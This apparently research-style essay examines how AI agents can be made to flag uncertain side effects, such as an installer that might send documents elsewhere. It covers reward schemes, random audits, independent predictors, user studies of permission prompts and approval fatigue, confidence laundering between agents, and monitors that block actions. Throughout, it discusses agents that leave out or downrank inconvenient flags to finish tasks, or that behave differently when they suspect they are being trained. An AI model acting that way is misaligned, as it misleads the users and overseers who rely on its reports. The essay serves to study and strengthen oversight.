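If a company improves its agent after training by using tasks that customers approved and rated highly, the agent again loses reward whenever a flag leads a customer to refuse. A sandbox also cannot supply a result for a task that involves a real payment or a real reply from another person.

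A developer could instead reward justified flags. Suppose a flagged action is blocked and then replayed, and the agent gets c points if the harm occurs. Flagging a harm with probability p then earns pc points on average, while staying silent and finishing earns 1 point, so the agent flags whenever p is above 1/c. If c is 5, it flags risks above 20%, as the reviewer would want. To get the agent to flag a 1% risk, c would have to exceed 100, and the agent would receive those points in only one replay out of a hundred on average.

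This reward is given for a flag only when something bad happens, though a flag can be justified even if the installer turns out to be harmless. It would be fairer to reward flags in constructed cases where the evaluator knows that the visible evidence doesn't settle the question, such as the paired installers described earlier. Even then, an agent that earns points for flags has a reason to choose installers it can't predict. The developer can prevent this during training by setting the command in advance, as in the proposed loop, but not when the agent picks its own tools.

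*Random audits* take less work than replaying every action, but the penalties have to be larger. Suppose the developer replays 5% of the actions that ran and penalises each harm that the agent left out. If the risk of harm is 30%, the agent is caught in 1.5% of cases, so the penalty must be above 67 points to outweigh the point it gains by staying silent. If only half of such harms show up in the sandbox, the penalty must be above 133. The penalty is also the same for an agent that never thought of the network as for one that hid its doubts.

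An auditor can avoid both problems by checking the agent's statement against the log of its actions. If the log shows that the agent never followed the short link, and the agent didn't say so in its request, the auditor has established the omission whether or not anything went wrong. If the auditor checks 5% of actions, a penalty above 20 points is then enough, and an agent that was honestly unaware of some effect isn't penalized. This seems to be the best use of audits, since the log already records what the agent read.

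But the log doesn't contain what the model learned in training, so an auditor can't use it to show that the agent remembered complaints about the converter and left them out. An agent could also open a long page of documentation just to have it in the log. And audits deter an agent only if it can't tell when it is being audited. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed that this model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might affect later training. In their examples, it appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared. But a model that reasons this way could also flag unpredictable side effects carefully when it suspects it is being trained and say less at other times. Audits of real use, chosen after the action has run, would be harder to anticipate.

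Finally, a developer can compare the agent's statement with the predictions of an *independent effect predictor*, such as the program by Zhang and colleagues that reads project files. If the program predicts a network connection that the agent hasn't mentioned, a person can investigate. The predictor's role doesn't include finishing the task, so the reviewer's threshold creates no incentive to distort its figures.

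The developer could also score the agent on how much better its forecast was than a rival's. Boeken and colleagues mention a similar proposal by Hudson (2025), in which several forecasters compete and one's gain is another's loss. If two forecasters have the same information, steering the decision towards an easy case helps both equally, so neither improves its score by doing it. But if both are copies of an agent that also earns points for finished tasks, both still have a reason to report 19%.

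An independent predictor can expose an agent that hides something the project's files reveal. It helps least in cases like an installer without source code, where it may have nothing to read and flags matter most. An agent that learns to satisfy the predictor could end up flagging only what the predictor can find. If such an agent remembers complaints about the converter that the predictor cannot access, neither the agent's statement nor the predictor's will mention the risk, and their agreement will look reassuring.

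## How people and other agents respond to flags

Suppose an agent flags that it can't tell whether the PDF converter sends documents to another computer. The flag protects the user only if somebody reads it and makes a better decision, such as turning off the network. No published study seems to have tested whether people respond this way to flags about side effects. The closest evidence is about ordinary permission prompts, and much of it is discouraging.

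### How carefully people read permission prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see in Claude Code. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

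About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command when it came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the timing, so the testers who saw the command late may have differed from the others. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, if most people approve an openly dangerous command, many would probably overlook a sentence about something the agent doesn't know.

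In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle agents' requests. Of these, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 33.6% skimming them and 20.6% approving by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they check more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so a flag that names a serious effect might get more attention than the command alone.

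*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who were asked about every action approved 40.3% of these seven. In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and people saw 10 prompts. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds in the first group, but approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions.

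People in a third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some of this group without randomisation, which weakens the comparison, but reducing the number of prompts didn't by itself make people more discerning. The decisions took only about two minutes in total, so fatigue had little time to build up.

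### What makes a prompt more useful

Better information seems to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested prompts on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half the requests violated the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor `report.csv`. The request looks fine, but the agent built that file from the raw invoices several steps earlier.

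| What the prompt shows | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version has a sentence just above the buttons explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. This sentence adds no facts to those in the log, and the evidence that it reduces wrong approvals is weak. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

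The best prompt also made people refuse more harmless requests. If people behaved the same way when only one request in 100 was a violation, switching from the short description to this prompt would cause about 19 extra refusals of harmless requests for each extra violation stopped. That might be worthwhile for leaked invoices, but hardly for temporary files.

Prompts also seem to work best when they appear right next to the risk. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the fault passed the visible checks, participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

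Participants who saw the agent fail visibly fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and across all tasks an earlier visible failure made no difference. If the pattern is real, a warning at the start of a session would soon lose its effect, so the agent should put each flag beside the action it concerns.

### Stated uncertainty and reliance

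Several experiments have tested how people respond when an AI states its uncertainty, but mostly in question answering, where the AI takes no action. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers written by a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw it as a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on the uncertain words.

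Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more. The two kinds of score didn't increase agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step also looked up less information elsewhere. None of the versions reliably improved accuracy. The scores came from standard methods that are often overconfident, so better scores might have helped more.

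A detailed flag could have a similar effect. A user who reads three careful paragraphs about the converter might feel that somebody has already checked it and skip the trial run recommended in the flag. But a flag can also include a safer way to carry out the action, which a score on a medical answer can't. So the medical study is a reason to test detailed flags, but it doesn't show that they would fail.

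The wording of a flag matters too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. This favours "I can't tell whether the converter sends your documents anywhere" over "Network activity is uncertain."

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that even a well-calibrated probability is of little use if the reader can't tell whether it concerns the facts, the risk of the action or the reliability of the plan. A bare "70% confident" beside an install button could mean any of these. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that agents' stated confidence may mislead users, and calls for user studies to find out which forms of uncertainty people can interpret and act on.

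### Approval fatigue

If people already approve prompts without reading them, adding flags could make the problem worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. They may also turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 80 of them users had approved actions automatically. A policy like the one described earlier, which asked for approval in 17 of 18 cases, could easily lead users to approve actions automatically too, and so miss the important warnings.

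An agent can group its flags so that the user reviews a whole plan instead of 30 commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans, though they may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they noticed a risk. Grouping can also make it easy to miss a flag about private documents among nine flags about temporary files.

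The agent should therefore also rank the flags, with irreversible effects and effects on other people first. It should show only the flags that could change the decision and log the rest. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a similar division for actions, in which low-risk steps may need only logging and a later check, while high-impact steps generally need a preview or approval.

However, an agent trying to finish its task has a reason to rank an awkward flag low. A fixed rule, such as always listing any possible transfer of private files first, would limit this. The rule would sometimes put a harmless case first, but it wouldn't depend on the agent's judgement.

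Researchers could easily adapt Anthropic's experiment to test whether these flags work. Some testers would see a dangerous command without a flag, and others would see it with one, after either 5 or 50 earlier flags. The experiment should also include harmless commands with equally alarming flags, because otherwise a flag that made people refuse everything would appear to work.

### False reassurance

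A list of unknowns may lead the reader to think that everything not on it is safe. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) argue that AI systems can have side effects on what people know and believe, as well as on physical objects. In one of their simulations, a robot cooks in a kitchen with a wet floor. A person who comes in later can't see that the floor is wet, but can see a warning sign. If the robot takes the shortest route, it knocks the sign over, and the person assumes the floor is dry and slips.

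Klassen and colleagues prevented this by adding the person's expected result, given what the person could observe, to the robot's reward. The person lost 10 points by slipping, which counted as about 40 for the robot, while the robot lost only 2 by walking around the sign. A robot rewarded only for its own task knocked the sign over. So did a robot whose reward included the person's result but was calculated as if the person could see everything. An agent that assumed its user already had all the information it had would also have no reason to flag anything.

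Their approach suggests judging a list of flags by its effect on the reader as well as by whether each entry is true, though they don't discuss such lists. Three accurate flags about temporary files could do more harm than good if they convinced the user that a backup was unnecessary. Another of their simulations shows how even a true belief can cause harm. The robot leaves a cupboard open, and the person finds food there, doesn't know that it has expired, eats it and gets sick. A true flag about one converter might similarly send a user to a worse one whose problems nobody has mentioned.

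There is some direct evidence of false reassurance with agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, the 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by about 0.85 standard deviations. The sample was small, and participants were checking finished answers rather than planned actions, but the result is worrying because a list of assumptions is quite similar to a list of flags.

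The agent can reduce this risk by stating what the list covers: "I checked which files the installer changed during one run with the network off. I haven't checked what it does later." The approval form described earlier, with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" for each class of effect, would also help. Neither measure covers effects outside the listed classes. But a user who sees only "Download and run PDF converter" may assume even more, so omitting the list would not solve the problem.

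### Who is responsible after an approval?

Suppose the agent flags that it can't tell what a file converter does with documents, the user clicks "yes", and a confidential contract leaks. The developer could point to the approval record and blame the user, but the user knew even less about the program than the agent did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

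Many users also lack the skill to investigate. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden faults, compared with 57.1% for advanced programmers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that the usual descriptions and summaries of an agent's steps create "an illusion of accountability", because they don't give people enough help to verify the work. A flag could create the same illusion if the user can't assess or reduce the danger it describes.

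A flag should come with a way to resolve or avoid the risk. For the converter, the buttons could be "Try it with the network off", "Use a different program" and "Install it anyway", with the first as the default. The user then has to judge only how much the documents matter, not what an unknown installer does. People seem willing to accept such offers, since 82.2% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

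If the agent can't offer a safer option, it should tell the user, and if the possible harm is serious, it should recommend not installing the converter. The user may still accept the risk, but the developer shouldn't treat a click as informed consent if the only alternative was to abandon the task. The developer could have provided a sandbox, and the converter's maker could have documented what the program sends. An approval record that includes the flag and the available options would help show who could have prevented the leak.

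### How doubt disappears between agents

Agents also hand work to other agents. For example, one agent might search for a converter and pass an installation command to a second agent, which runs it. The first agent may have seriously doubted the download page, but the second receives only the command. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence laundering.

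They explain it with an agent choosing between three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in the other 36%, 34% and 30%. Either way, it passes on only the first query, so the receiving program cannot distinguish the two cases, just as a policy could not distinguish the two `npm run build` projects from the command alone. The program would have to gather new evidence.

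Shi and colleagues propose sending some of the first model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. They tested this with a small model, Qwen-1.5B, which answered questions by searching the web. For each question, they collected 20 answers, grouped them by meaning, and counted the model as uncertain if the answers were spread over many groups. They tested how well a second component could identify these uncertain cases from different kinds of message.

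| Message passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The hidden state worked best, but the third row is more relevant to flags, because a flag is also a written description. Measured by AUROC, the description conveyed much more than a single score did. The accuracy figures are less impressive. Under one threshold that Shi and colleagues report, the model was uncertain about 79% of the questions. If they used that threshold here, always answering "uncertain" would have been about as accurate as using the description.

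The remedy also requires access to the model's internals, which many companies don't provide, and people can't read hidden states. The experiment measured whether a component could detect uncertainty about answers, but it didn't test whether a second agent would then make better decisions about actions.

For side effects, a simpler partial remedy would be for the software connecting the agents to require a field for flags in every message and reject a command if the field is blank. A flag would stay attached to the command until an agent supplied evidence that resolved it. If the second agent shortened the message before asking the user for approval, the software would copy the flag across unchanged. This would preserve only the doubts that the first agent wrote down.

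### What a policy program can do with a flag

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. However, the experiment tested the classifier on commands rather than flags, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", where "unknown" means that its record of earlier steps is incomplete. When software blocked both violations and unknowns, the number of attack runs in which one agent carried out a forbidden action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120. The agent also completed slightly fewer harmless runs, 100 instead of 104 out of 120. In a test where part of the record was missing, it completed only 92. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with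 a statement of what evidence is missing.

A policy program has other options before it interrupts anyone. It could respond to the converter flag in four ways:

- **Inspect.** The program could look for documentation of what the converter sends, or check the downloaded file against reports of harmful software. Anthropic's classifier does something similar for code. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, it receives the project's current status, and before code is uploaded, it checks whether the destination is public.
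- **Contain.** It could run the converter with the network off.
- **Delay.** It could wait until a backup has finished or the user has returned. If the converter came out yesterday and the task isn't urgent, waiting a week would give other people time to discover problems.
- **Escalate.** It could ask a person, and include what it has already tried. In Claude Code, the software returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

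The program should generally choose the quickest or easiest response that addresses the effect named in the flag. To do this, it needs the four parts of a good flag in separate fields. A flag that said only "This action may be risky" would leave it little choice but to block the action or ask.

The program also shouldn't relax its ordinary checks when an agent reports no unknowns, since the agent could be wrong or hiding something. The monitor built by Hossain and colleagues never relies on the agent's account of what it did. A flag could add to the program's restrictions, but the program would lift restrictions only on independent evidence. Where possible, it should inspect or contain a flagged action instead of blocking it. The agent can then often still finish its task, so it has less reason to omit the flag next time.
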